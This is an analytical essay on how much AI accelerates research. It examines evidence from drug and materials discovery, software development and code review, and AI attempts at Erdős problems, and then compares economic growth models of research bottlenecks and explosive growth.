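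A-Lab's success rate is therefore 71% by the original count and zero by the critics'. The critics' case is stronger because they checked the individual products and explained how the errors arose. Automation had made the experiments cheaper, but experts still had to spend time judging the products reliably. As with the drug trials, there was no comparison group, so these results measure what the systems produced but not how much they sped up materials science.

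### Code that nobody uses

Software should be an easier case. Oettl notes that in software, unlike drugs and materials, testing is digital too, so AI can repeat almost the entire process thousands of times without physical tests. Software development also leaves detailed records of each stage. Developers save their changes in bundles called commits, submit them to colleagues for review in pull requests, and publish a version as a release when it is ready for users.

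*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, before and after they started using AI. The study covered three kinds of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that write code alongside the developer; and autonomous agents that carry out a whole task on their own. The table shows the increase in each type of output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. The last column is the sum of the separate effects.

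| Output | Autocomplete | Agents alongside | Autonomous agents | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | none possible | 30% |

With all three tools, developers write 17 times as many lines of code but publish only 1.3 times as many releases. These totals combine estimates from different groups of developers, including some who adopted autocomplete as early as 2022, so no single group experienced the whole increase.

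Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human work. In the version that best fits the autocomplete data, human work is hard to replace. If one stage's output rises by a factor x and human work stays the same, the next stage's output rises by a factor of

(0.75 · x^(−3) + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Autocomplete raised lines of code by a factor of 3.28. The formula then gives a factor of 1.54 for files, close to the 1.51 in the data. Applying it four more times gives a 9% increase in releases, close to the actual 10%. Even if AI produced unlimited code, files would rise by only 59% and releases by 9.5%, because human work at the later stages is a weak link.

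This ceiling applies only while AI just writes code. Newer agents also assemble commits and pull requests, and their effects at these stages are generally larger than the formula predicts. The bottleneck is moving towards the user as AI takes over more stages, so the 30% figure for releases applies only to tools up to the end of 2025.

Demirer and colleagues provide good evidence that AI caused most of the increase in coding. Developers chose when to adopt AI and may have done so just before a busy period, so the researchers compared each of them with a similar developer who was active on the same date a year earlier, before many developers used these tools. They also applied this method to two tools without AI. One had no lasting effect on commits, and the other raised them by 23%, far less than the 109% for agents that work alongside the developer. The estimate for releases is less certain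 because it is based on the minority of developers who had published any in the weeks before adoption.

More new software is also reaching the app stores. Apple's App Store received between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. Yet total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, did not rise in any store that reports it. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%.

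Demirer and colleagues conclude that the additional apps have brought users little benefit. That may be slightly too pessimistic, because if the number of new apps doubles while the share with at least ten ratings falls from 21% to 14%, a third more apps still reach ten ratings. But users did not spend more of their attention on new apps in total. The extra apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet. App stores also have no control group, so the rise in new apps is weaker evidence about AI than the comparison of developers.

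Established software shows no surge either. *So where are all the AI apps?* (2026) looks at the 1,500 most downloaded packages for the programming language Python, which programmers use to build other software. The typical package had five or six releases every year from 2018 to 2025. The number of releases is only a rough measure, since each one can contain more improvements than before, but such a steady rate is hard to reconcile with a many-fold rise in useful software.

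### Who reviews the code

If human work is the weak link, work should pile up where people check the code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines this inside a single company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told developers to use AI to double their pull requests within a year. The study followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

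The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. They also became larger, so developers were not just splitting their work into smaller pieces. When a developer adopted AI, the gain was about 12% in code projects the company had started before 2022, compared with 44% in newer ones.

Part of the doubling came from a general trend at the company. He and colleagues therefore compared the change in each developer's output after adoption with that of other developers in the same months, which gives a smaller increase, by a factor of 1.46. Two stricter methods put the average effect of adoption at about 14% and 18%, and neither result is statistically clear. These methods probably underestimate an effect that grows with experience. Developers also chose when and how much to use AI, so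 the study is strong evidence that AI raised output, but not of how much.

The number of pull requests at the company tripled, while the number of people reviewing them rose by half. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and AI reviewed 84%, up from 19%.

| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share reviewed by a human | 89% | 68% |
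| Share with a human's written comments | 39% | 21% |
| Share reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout. Reviewers approved most of the additional ones without comment, so careful human review seemed to be in fixed supply.

But the shortage did not stop the company from accepting the code. Developers later had to undo about the same share of changes as before, and AI-written code did not seem to need immediate repairs more often. Either automated review was good enough, or much of the human review had never been necessary, or the damage will only appear later. He and colleagues cannot tell which explanation is right because their data do not cover system failures or how hard the code will be to maintain. If it is one of the first two, human review is a weak link that companies can partly remove.

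As coding became cheaper, the company's spending on its main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. By the end, it was spending about $19 per pull request, which is little compared with a developer's salary but more than ten times as much as nine months earlier.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds a similar decline in review at other companies. Across 224 organisations, most of them AI developers, human reviewers write fewer comments per thousand lines of code than in early 2024, whether or not the code was written with AI. The drop suggests that reviewers are reading less closely, although the code may also have needed less correction.

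There is some evidence against a growing bottleneck. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) compares pull requests from five AI agents with pull requests from humans and finds that developers accepted the agents' faster on average. Simpler tasks may explain the speed. Reviewers wrote more comments on the work of four of the five agents than on human work, so inattention does not explain it.

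### Open problems in mathematics

In mathematics, AI has made it easy to produce possible proofs, and a computer can often check them with little effort too. Mathematicians can write a theorem and its proof in Lean, a programming language whose software verifies every logical step. They can then rely on a proof that passes without having to trust the person or AI that wrote it.

Much of the evidence concerns the questions left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects on a website. Early claims about these problems showed the need for careful checking. As SiliconANGLE (2026) recounts, OpenAI's Kevin Weil claimed in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom replied that the model had only found published solutions he had not known about. The literature search was useful but added no new mathematics.

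Such announcements also leave out the problems that an AI tried and failed to solve. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, avoid this by giving every AI the same fixed list. Bloom chose 68 of 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty. An AI has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean without human help, in one attempt, with at most $300 and 72 hours per problem.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%). At the full budget, 68 attempts cost $20,400, so each solution cost at most about $10,200, including the failed attempts. This is one of the few cases in which both the hit rate and the testing cost are known. By the standards of professional research, $10,200 is cheap for solving an open problem of some importance. But the results are limited by the budget, since an AI might solve more problems with more money or several attempts at each.

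People and AI systems working outside the test's limits have solved more. According to Epoch AI (2026), the research organisation that runs the benchmark, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by late October 2026, less than two months after its launch. This count includes solutions found with or without AI, so one can't credit all 17 to AI or work out the cost per solution. Still, a quarter of a list chosen for its difficulty was solved within weeks, which is faster than one would expect if researchers had used up the easy problems long ago.

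The benchmark gives clear causal evidence of what an AI can do by itself, because the problems were open when Bloom chose them and none of the tested models had training data recent enough to contain the later solutions. It doesn't show whether AI has accelerated mathematics as a whole. That would require a comparison with the rate at which mathematicians solved similar problems before, and attention to the list may itself have drawn people to these 68 problems.

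Mathematicians still have work to do after a proof is verified. When OpenAI presented ten results with Lean proofs in the summer of 2026, SiliconANGLE noted that somebody still had to confirm that each formal statement matched the open problem and judge whether the result mattered. A small mistake in translating a problem into Lean can turn a hard question into a trivial one. At the time, none of the ten results had been peer reviewed.

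In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many come with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that those without them could contain errors. If a specialist needed a week to read each manuscript, reading them all would take one person about 14 years. Mathematicians can use Lean for most of this work where a formal proof exists, but they still have to judge which of the 722 are worth building on.

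## What models say AI would change

In drugs, materials and software, AI made an early step of research easy, but a later step then limited the results. Economists have modeled how large the overall gain can be in such cases. Their predictions range from less than 1% more output over ten years to infinite income around 2060, because the economists disagree about which limiting factors AI removes and how much the remaining ones matter.

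The low figure comes from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, who estimates that AI will raise output by at most 0.9% over ten years. He counts only its effects on ordinary work. Agrawal and colleagues point out in *AI in Science* that he leaves out research because he considers large advances there unlikely within that time. The higher predictions all assume that AI speeds up research itself.

### Four stages of research

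Agrawal and colleagues divide research into four stages. In their main example, a team wants a drug that binds to a malfunctioning protein. The team first notices that no such drug exists (the question) and works out what kind of molecule might do the job (the idea). It then picks particular molecules to try (the design) and tests them. The number of results per researcher in a given period is

α · βA · γ · δ

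- α is the probability that the team finds a question.
- βA is the probability that it finds an idea to answer the question. This grows with the stock of knowledge, A.
- γ is the probability that a design passes its test.
- δ is the number of tests one researcher can carry out.

Suppose α is 0.5, βA is 0.2, γ is 0.01 and δ is 10. Each researcher then gets 0.01 results per period, so a hundred researchers get one. If AI picks designs that are ten times as likely to work, output rises tenfold. Running ten times as many tests would have the same effect. But α can only double and βA can only rise fivefold, because no probability can exceed 1. Even with perfect questions, ideas and designs, a researcher running ten tests per period could get no more than ten results, one for each test.

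Multiplying the gains from each stage makes sense if AI improves the team's choices. If AI only makes a stage faster, the gain is much smaller, because the team still has to complete the other stages. Suppose a project takes ten years: one for the question, one for the idea, three for the design and five for testing. The table compares the two calculations for this project. Its last column ignores the upper limits on the probabilities.

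| Improvement | Length of project | Gain if the times add up | Gain if the stages multiply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design, tenfold | 7.3 years | 1.4 times | 10 times |
| Testing, tenfold | 5.5 years | 1.8 times | 10 times |
| Question, idea and design, tenfold each | 5.5 years | 1.8 times | 1,000 times |
| Question, idea and design become instant | 5 years | 2 times | unlimited |
| All four stages, tenfold each | 1 year | 10 times | 10,000 times |

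If testing takes up half of the total time, making everything else instant only doubles output. Better designs can raise output further because they also reduce the number of tests needed. If one test in a hundred succeeds (γ = 0.01), a team needs a hundred tests to find one success. If better designs raise γ to 0.1, it needs only ten. When the tests run one after another, five years of testing shrink to six months, even though each test takes as long as before.

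This saving can go no further once the first design works, because the team still has to test it. A drug needs years of trials in people even if the company picks the right molecule immediately. AI-designed drugs have so far passed phase II trials about as often as other drugs, so the evidence that AI makes better choices at that stage is weak.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested that AI should be good at choosing designs when there are too many combinations to try them all, a clear measure of success, and enough real or simulated data to train on. Predicting the shapes of proteins met all three conditions. Choosing a worthwhile research question usually lacks a clear measure of success, because nobody can score a question in advance.

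AI can still help with questions. Agrawal and colleagues describe a study by Ludwig and Mullainathan, who knew that a defendant's face helps predict whether a judge will keep them in jail before trial, but not which features matter. An algorithm found the pattern and altered photographs of defendants to make release more likely, but people had to put into words what had changed. They noticed that the altered faces looked better groomed, which is not surprising, and also fuller, which few researchers would have thought of.

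Agrawal and colleagues expect some stages to need human judgement for about the next ten years, though they don't rule out that AI will eventually match it. They deliberately exclude explosive growth from their model. In a footnote, they explain that such growth is trivial to produce in models of combinatorial search, and that they would consider even a rise in growth from 2% to 4% a year transformational. Their model is therefore useful for finding bottlenecks, but it can't show whether AI would make growth explode.

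### How many tasks AI does, and how well

Real projects consist of many more than four tasks. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, argues that AI's effect on any field depends on the share of research tasks it can do, on how productive it is at them, and on how strongly slow tasks hold back the rest. For a fixed research budget, his model gives the following gain over research by people alone:

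gain = [a · C^(−k) + (1 − a)]^(−1/k)

Here a is the share of tasks that AI does, and C is how many times more work a dollar buys from AI than from people. The number k, a simplified form of his measure, lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when bottlenecks are stronger. When k is 1, every project needs all tasks in fixed proportions, so extra work on one task cannot make up for too little work on another.

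The table shows the gain for different shares of tasks. All columns except the last use a k of 0.5, which corresponds to the average that Jones considers realistic for research.

| Share of tasks AI does | AI 10 times as productive per dollar | 100 times | AI free and instant | Free and instant, fixed proportions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4 | 2 |
| 90% | 6.8 | 28 | 100 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.6 | 84 | 10,000 | 100 |

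If AI does half the tasks and is already 100 times as productive as people, making it infinitely productive adds only about a fifth to the rate of progress. Teaching the same AI to do 90% of the tasks makes progress more than eight times as fast. Once AI is good at the tasks it does, extending it to new ones speeds up progress far more than improving it further.

In an online talk for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, *AI in Research & Development* (2026), Benjamin Jones says that if AI makes half of all research tasks infinitely productive and the other half stay as they are, output only doubles. The table gives a fourfold gain for the same case because the 2025 model lets the laboratory stop paying for the first half of the tasks and hire twice as many people for the second half. How far bottlenecks limit the gain therefore depends partly on whether researchers can retrain, since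 a chemist whose design work AI has taken over can't necessarily run a clinical trial.

The history of other machines supports his caution. He estimates that the number of calculations a dollar buys has risen by a factor of about 10^17 over five decades, while economy-wide productivity has roughly tripled. In research, statistical software does in seconds what would take an economist a lifetime by hand, but economics has not obviously progressed many times faster since. These comparisons are rough, because nobody can measure progress in economics well, and that progress might have slowed without the software.

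Benjamin Jones also derives a rule for small improvements. If AI and other machines account for 10% of a field's research spending, making them 10% more productive speeds up progress by about 1%. As machines improve, laboratories spend more of their money on the tasks people still do, so the machines' share of spending falls. In the example where AI does half the tasks and k is 0.5, its share falls from 50% when it is as productive as people to 9% when it is 100 times as productive.

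Errors create a further bottleneck. Jones notes that 98% is a very good score on a test, but a rocket will not fly if 2% of its parts fail. If AI gets each step of a 100-step project right 98% of the time, the project succeeds only 13% of the time unless somebody finds the mistakes.

AI might help most by easing the burden of knowledge. Jones cites research by Hill and colleagues showing that papers have less impact the further scientists move from their earlier work, and that this penalty has grown since the 1970s. A language model trained on every field isn't limited to one specialism, so it could suggest combinations that no single person knows enough to see. Somebody would still have to carry out all the later tasks.

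### A thousand times more tests or researchers

AI could increase the number of tests, for example by screening recipes on a computer, or it could increase the number of researchers by doing everything a researcher does. In the search models, these two changes have very different effects. The following figures apply Kortum's and Charles Jones's formulas to round numbers. Neither of them published these figures.

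In Kortum's model with a Pareto tail, the best productivity so far is K^(1/β), where K is the total number of recipes people have ever tested. If β is 2, multiplying K by 1,000 raises productivity by a factor of √1000, or about 32.

This would take a while, because the new tests have to outnumber all the old ones. Suppose K was growing by 4% a year and laboratories now run a thousand times as many tests each year as they otherwise would. After one year, K is 41 times its old size, and productivity is about six times its old level. After 25 years, productivity is about 25 times what it would have been without AI. The ratio then slowly approaches 32, while growth returns to its old rate.

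In Charles Jones's model, researchers already know the productivity of all 2^N recipes that can be made from N ingredients. A thousandfold increase in the number of recipes is equivalent to adding only about ten ingredients, because 1,000 is close to 2^10. If there are 1,000 ingredients to start with and the distribution of recipe productivity has an exponential tail, that increase raises productivity by 1%, about as much as six months of ordinary growth.

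In the same model, a thousand times as many researchers would have a far larger effect, because they would add ingredients faster. If people were adding 20 ingredients a year to a stock of 1,000, they would instead add 20,000 a year, as long as researchers don't duplicate one another's work (λ = 1) and past discoveries make new ones neither easier nor harder (φ = 0). After one year, the stock would be 21,000, and productivity would be 21 times as high. If ingredients became much harder to add as they accumulated (φ = −2), the stock would reach only about 3,900.

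| What rises a thousandfold | Assumptions | Lasting effect on productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Recipes tested | Pareto tail, β = 2 | 32 times as high |
| Recipes tested | exponential tail, a million earlier tests | 50% higher |
| Recipes tested | exponential tail, all recipes from 1,000 ingredients | 1% higher |
| Researchers | 2^N recipes, exponential tail, φ = 0 | 1,000 times as high |
| Researchers | 2^N recipes, exponential tail, φ = −2 | 10 times as high |

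The last two rows are only as believable as Jones's assumption that researchers can find the best of all possible recipes. AI researchers who add 20,000 ingredients also create vastly more recipes to screen. If they had to test recipes one at a time, one of the first two rows would apply instead.

AI researchers might also duplicate one another's work more than people do, because copies of one system have the same training. If λ is 0.5, multiplying the number of researchers by 1,000 has the same effect as multiplying it by 32 without duplication. If φ is also −2, productivity would be only about three times as high.

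In Weitzman's model, cheaper testing permanently raises growth, because a useful idea always costs the same and the research budget grows with output. In the version that gives capital a weight of one third, making a useful idea ten times cheaper raises growth from 2% to about 9% a year. In the search models, by contrast, a one-time increase in testing or in the number of researchers does not change the long-run growth rate.

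AI would do little about obsolescence, because in the model by Solé and colleagues, faster invention also makes older inventions useless sooner. But obsolescence is probably the least important limit on innovation, since old technologies rarely disappear from the patent record without a replacement.

### When output pays for AI researchers

AI could have a much larger effect if the number of AI systems doing research kept growing with the economy. In Kremer's account of history, the feedback between people and ideas ended once higher income no longer led to more people. If people can buy computers that do research, higher income again leads to more researchers, and people can build computers much faster than they can raise children.

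Whether growth then explodes depends on how strong the feedback is. In Charles Jones's model, the condition follows in four steps, if production labour stays fixed and a constant share of output pays for AI research:

1. The number of ingredients added per year is proportional to R^λ · N^φ, where R is research effort.
2. Productivity, and therefore output, is proportional to N^(1/β). With an exponential tail β is 1, and with a normal tail it is 2.
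3. Research effort grows in proportion to output, so R is also proportional to N^(1/β).
4. Putting this into the first step makes the number of new ingredients per year proportional to N^(φ + λ/β).

The growth rate of N is therefore proportional to N^(φ + λ/β − 1). If φ + λ/β is greater than 1, each new ingredient raises the growth rate further, and N becomes infinite at a finite date. If g is the growth rate of N at the start, this happens after

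1 / ((φ + λ/β − 1) · g) years

The table shows what happens if N grows by 2% a year at the start and λ is 1.

| φ | β | φ + λ/β | Growth of N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | infinite after 100 years |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | stays at 2% |
| 0 | 2 | 0.5 | falls to 1% after 100 years |
| −2 | 1 | −1 | falls to 0.4% after 100 years |

If AI also increases research effort tenfold at the start, N initially grows by 20% instead of 2% in every row, and the explosion in the first row comes after ten years instead of a hundred. In the last two rows, the boost to growth fades over time.

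Published estimates fall on both sides of the threshold. Kremer's φ of 0.4 and λ of 1.2 add up to 1.6 if we treat his measure of technology as productivity, which implies an explosion. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity falls much faster, which corresponds to a φ of around −2 with a λ of 1, for a sum of about −1, far below the threshold. Their figures are the better guide here because Bloom and colleagues measured research effort directly.

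By this calculation, spending a constant share of output on AI research would not be enough for an explosion. But the calculation leaves out two things that would strengthen the feedback. Computers improve much faster than the rest of the economy, so the same money buys more AI research each year. AI and robots could also do more of the ordinary production work, which would raise output further.

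### Weak links in the whole economy

The Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti include both of these effects in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). They treat the economy as a long list of tasks that either people or machines can do. Ideas make machines better, and better machines take over more tasks, including those involved in producing ideas.

The tasks are weak links, because plenty of one can't make up for a shortage of another. How strongly they hold back output depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how well one task can replace another. If σ is 1 or more, unlimited output of one task makes total output unlimited. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of the economy, and nothing else changes, total output rises by a factor of

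(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software accounts for about 2% of the American economy, so infinitely productive software would raise output by only 0.9%. If machines became infinitely productive at half of all the work people do, which is perhaps everything a person can do at a computer, the affected share of the economy would be one third and output would rise by just under 20%. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) were 0.5, output would rise by 50% instead, and if it were 0.75, output would more than triple. The result depends heavily on σ, which economists know only roughly.

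These figures also assume that the people whose work machines take over do no other work afterwards. If they all moved to the remaining human tasks and were equally productive there, the gain with a σ of 0.3 would be about 48% instead of just under 20%. In practice, the gain would probably lie between the two, since an accountant can become an electrician, but that takes time.

Jones and Tonetti base their predictions on how automation worked in the past. They estimate that machines have improved at their tasks faster than people have at theirs, by at least three percentage points a year. Most growth therefore came from moving tasks from people to machines. If automation had stopped in 1950, the United States would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth since then.

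The paper's data on past automation come from ChatGPT, which listed important tasks in each industry and estimated when machines took them over. The paper calls this measurement "heroic". If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT estimated, machines in the private business sector may have improved only 0.1 percentage points a year faster than people, instead of at least 3.6. The main conclusion depends on these estimates, which nobody has checked against independent records.

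They then simulate two futures. In one, machines throughout the economy keep improving as they have in private business since 1950. In the other, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry. In the version of each future shown in the table, people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it.

| | As in the past | Like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
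| Growth at the start, in 2020 | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Growth later | 2.5% in 2075 | almost 10% in 2040 |
| Long run | 19% a year | infinite income just before 2060 |

In the first scenario, income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be with constant growth. Agrawal and colleagues, writing a few weeks earlier, reported a gain of 19% after 40 years. Their figure presumably comes from an earlier draft, so the exact number is not settled. Both gains are small compared with the doubling of income that ordinary growth would bring in that time.

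The second future looks wrong so far. It puts growth at 4.2% in 2020 and more than 6% by 2030, but the American economy has grown at about its usual rate in the 2020s. Computers may still be a good guide to how fast AI will improve, but the acceleration would have to start later than in the simulation.

If 3% of tasks always need people, growth doesn't explode in either future. Machines eventually do everything else almost for free, and growth falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. In the first future, this path is indistinguishable from the others for about 75 years. Even with perfect records of growth over the next few decades, we might therefore be unable to tell whether an explosion is coming.

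### How close is the threshold?

Jones and Tonetti's condition for an explosion has the same form as the one for Charles Jones's search model. They multiply λ/(1 − φ) by the percentage rise in income from 1% more ideas, and call the result Φ (capital phi). Growth explodes if Φ is above 1. In the search model, 1% more ingredients raises income by 1/β percent. Multiplying that by λ/(1 − φ) gives a number above 1 exactly when φ + λ/β is above 1.

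With a λ of 1 and a φ of −2, which Jones and Tonetti take from Bloom and colleagues, growth explodes only if a 1% increase in ideas raises income by more than 3%. It raises income by about 2.9% in the first future (a Φ of 0.95) and about 6.2% in the second (a Φ of 2.06). With an exponential tail, the search model gives a rise of only 1%. Most of the difference comes from machines, which improve by more than 4% for each 1% increase in ideas in the first future and by almost 10% in the second.

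The first future is therefore very close to the threshold. If φ were −1.8 instead of −2, Φ would be 1.02 and growth would eventually explode. But this close to the threshold, the explosion would take a very long time, and the next fifty years would look almost the same in both cases. In practice, the speed of the feedback matters more than whether it is just strong enough to cause an explosion.

Weak links delay the explosion even when Φ is well above 1. A calculation that ignores them and uses only the initial growth rate and Φ gives infinite income after 1/(1.06 × 4.2%), or about 23 years. In the full simulation, it takes almost 40 years because people still do some of the necessary tasks for most of that time.

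### Can research target the weak links?

In Jones and Tonetti's model, each new idea makes machines better at every task by the same percentage, so researchers can't concentrate on the weak links, the tasks that hold everything else back. In reality, they have good reason to concentrate on them, because a growing share of spending goes to the tasks that machines do badly. A company that automated building work or nursing could earn far more than one that made software slightly cheaper. If research shifted towards such tasks, the weak links would disappear sooner than in the simulation.

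This objection is plausible, but restaurants, schools and building firms have had the same incentive to automate for a century. Benjamin Jones points out that a restaurant meal still looks much as it did 50 years ago. Since Jones and Tonetti fit their model to past automation, their figures already reflect any past effort to automate the difficult tasks.

Benjamin Jones suggests that AI may be able to automate services such as medical diagnosis and legal work, where earlier machines helped little. If so, forecasts based on past automation may be too pessimistic about office work, though they could still be accurate for manual work.

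Another recent model, by Davidson and colleagues (2026), leaves more room for explosive growth. As *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) describes it, progress in one field of research helps the others, and growth can become infinite despite bottlenecks if AI takes over tasks fast enough. This is consistent with Jones and Tonetti, since growth also explodes in their second future. The two groups disagree mainly about how fast automation will be, which can't be determined from either model.

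Even where AI can do a task, companies may need decades to reorganise around it. Oettl cites electric motors, which raised factory productivity only 30 to 40 years after their introduction. Old factories had several storeys because belts carried power from a central steam engine, and replacing that engine with an electric motor changed little. The large gains came when firms built single-storey factories in which every machine had its own motor. Laboratories that add AI to their existing routines may be at the same early stage.

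### Safer combinations

AI may also change which ingredients people combine. In the model by Bazzichi and colleagues, any two ideas are some distance apart. Two ideas from the same branch of chemistry are close together, while an idea from physics and one from finance are far apart. Combinations of distant ideas succeed less often but add more knowledge when they do. The inventor of a successful combination earns a profit until somebody else's invention replaces it.

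In this model, AI makes all combinations easier, especially distant ones, which gives firms a reason to attempt more of them. But AI also helps their rivals, and a successful distant combination opens up more opportunities for those rivals than a nearby one does, so they may replace it sooner.

In Bazzichi and colleagues' main simulation, firms combine more distant ideas as AI does more research tasks, until it does about 80% of them. Beyond that, firms choose closer ideas. The switch happens at about 25% in another simulation, where distant inventions help rivals more and new firms enter research more easily. If distant inventions opened up no more opportunities for rivals than nearby ones, more automation would always lead firms to combine more distant ideas.

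Growth depends on the number of inventions per year and on how much each one adds. Closer combinations therefore don't necessarily slow growth, because firms can make more of them. The numbers below are only illustrative.

| Inventions per year | Knowledge added by each | Growth of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 2.4% |
| 1 | 3% | 3.0% |
| 1.5 | 1.5% | 2.2% |

In the main simulation, growth keeps rising after distance starts to fall (first two rows). In the other simulation, growth peaks when AI does about 70% of the tasks and then declines (last two rows). Bazzichi and colleagues also find that firms choose closer combinations than is best for society whenever an invention adds less than about 172% to existing knowledge. Hardly any invention comes near that figure, so firms would almost always choose combinations that are too close.

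The model can't show whether AI would cause an explosion, because Bazzichi and colleagues assume that AI never becomes cheaper relative to researchers' wages in the long run. They also use illustrative parameters rather than estimating them from data, so the turning points of 80% and 25% show that a reversal is possible but don't predict when it would happen.

Bazzichi and colleagues describe two models by Joshua Gans in which moderately capable AI leads scientists towards safe, incremental research, and only highly capable AI leads them to explore. In these models AI fills gaps between things people already know, so a weak system is useful only for questions close to existing answers. Bazzichi and colleagues found the opposite order in their own simulations, where a little automation encourages exploration.

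Hao and colleagues (2026) studied 41 million papers in the natural sciences and found that scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who don't, but that the range of topics has narrowed by 4.6%. Productive scientists may be more likely to adopt AI, so AI probably did not cause the whole threefold difference. The range of topics may have narrowed because AI works best where there is already plenty of data, rather than because of competition.

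Hill and Stein (2026) found that the second version of AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, led biologists to do more research on proteins whose structure nobody had known. AlphaFold gave them data about these neglected proteins, whereas a system that learns from the existing literature is most useful on subjects that many people have already studied.
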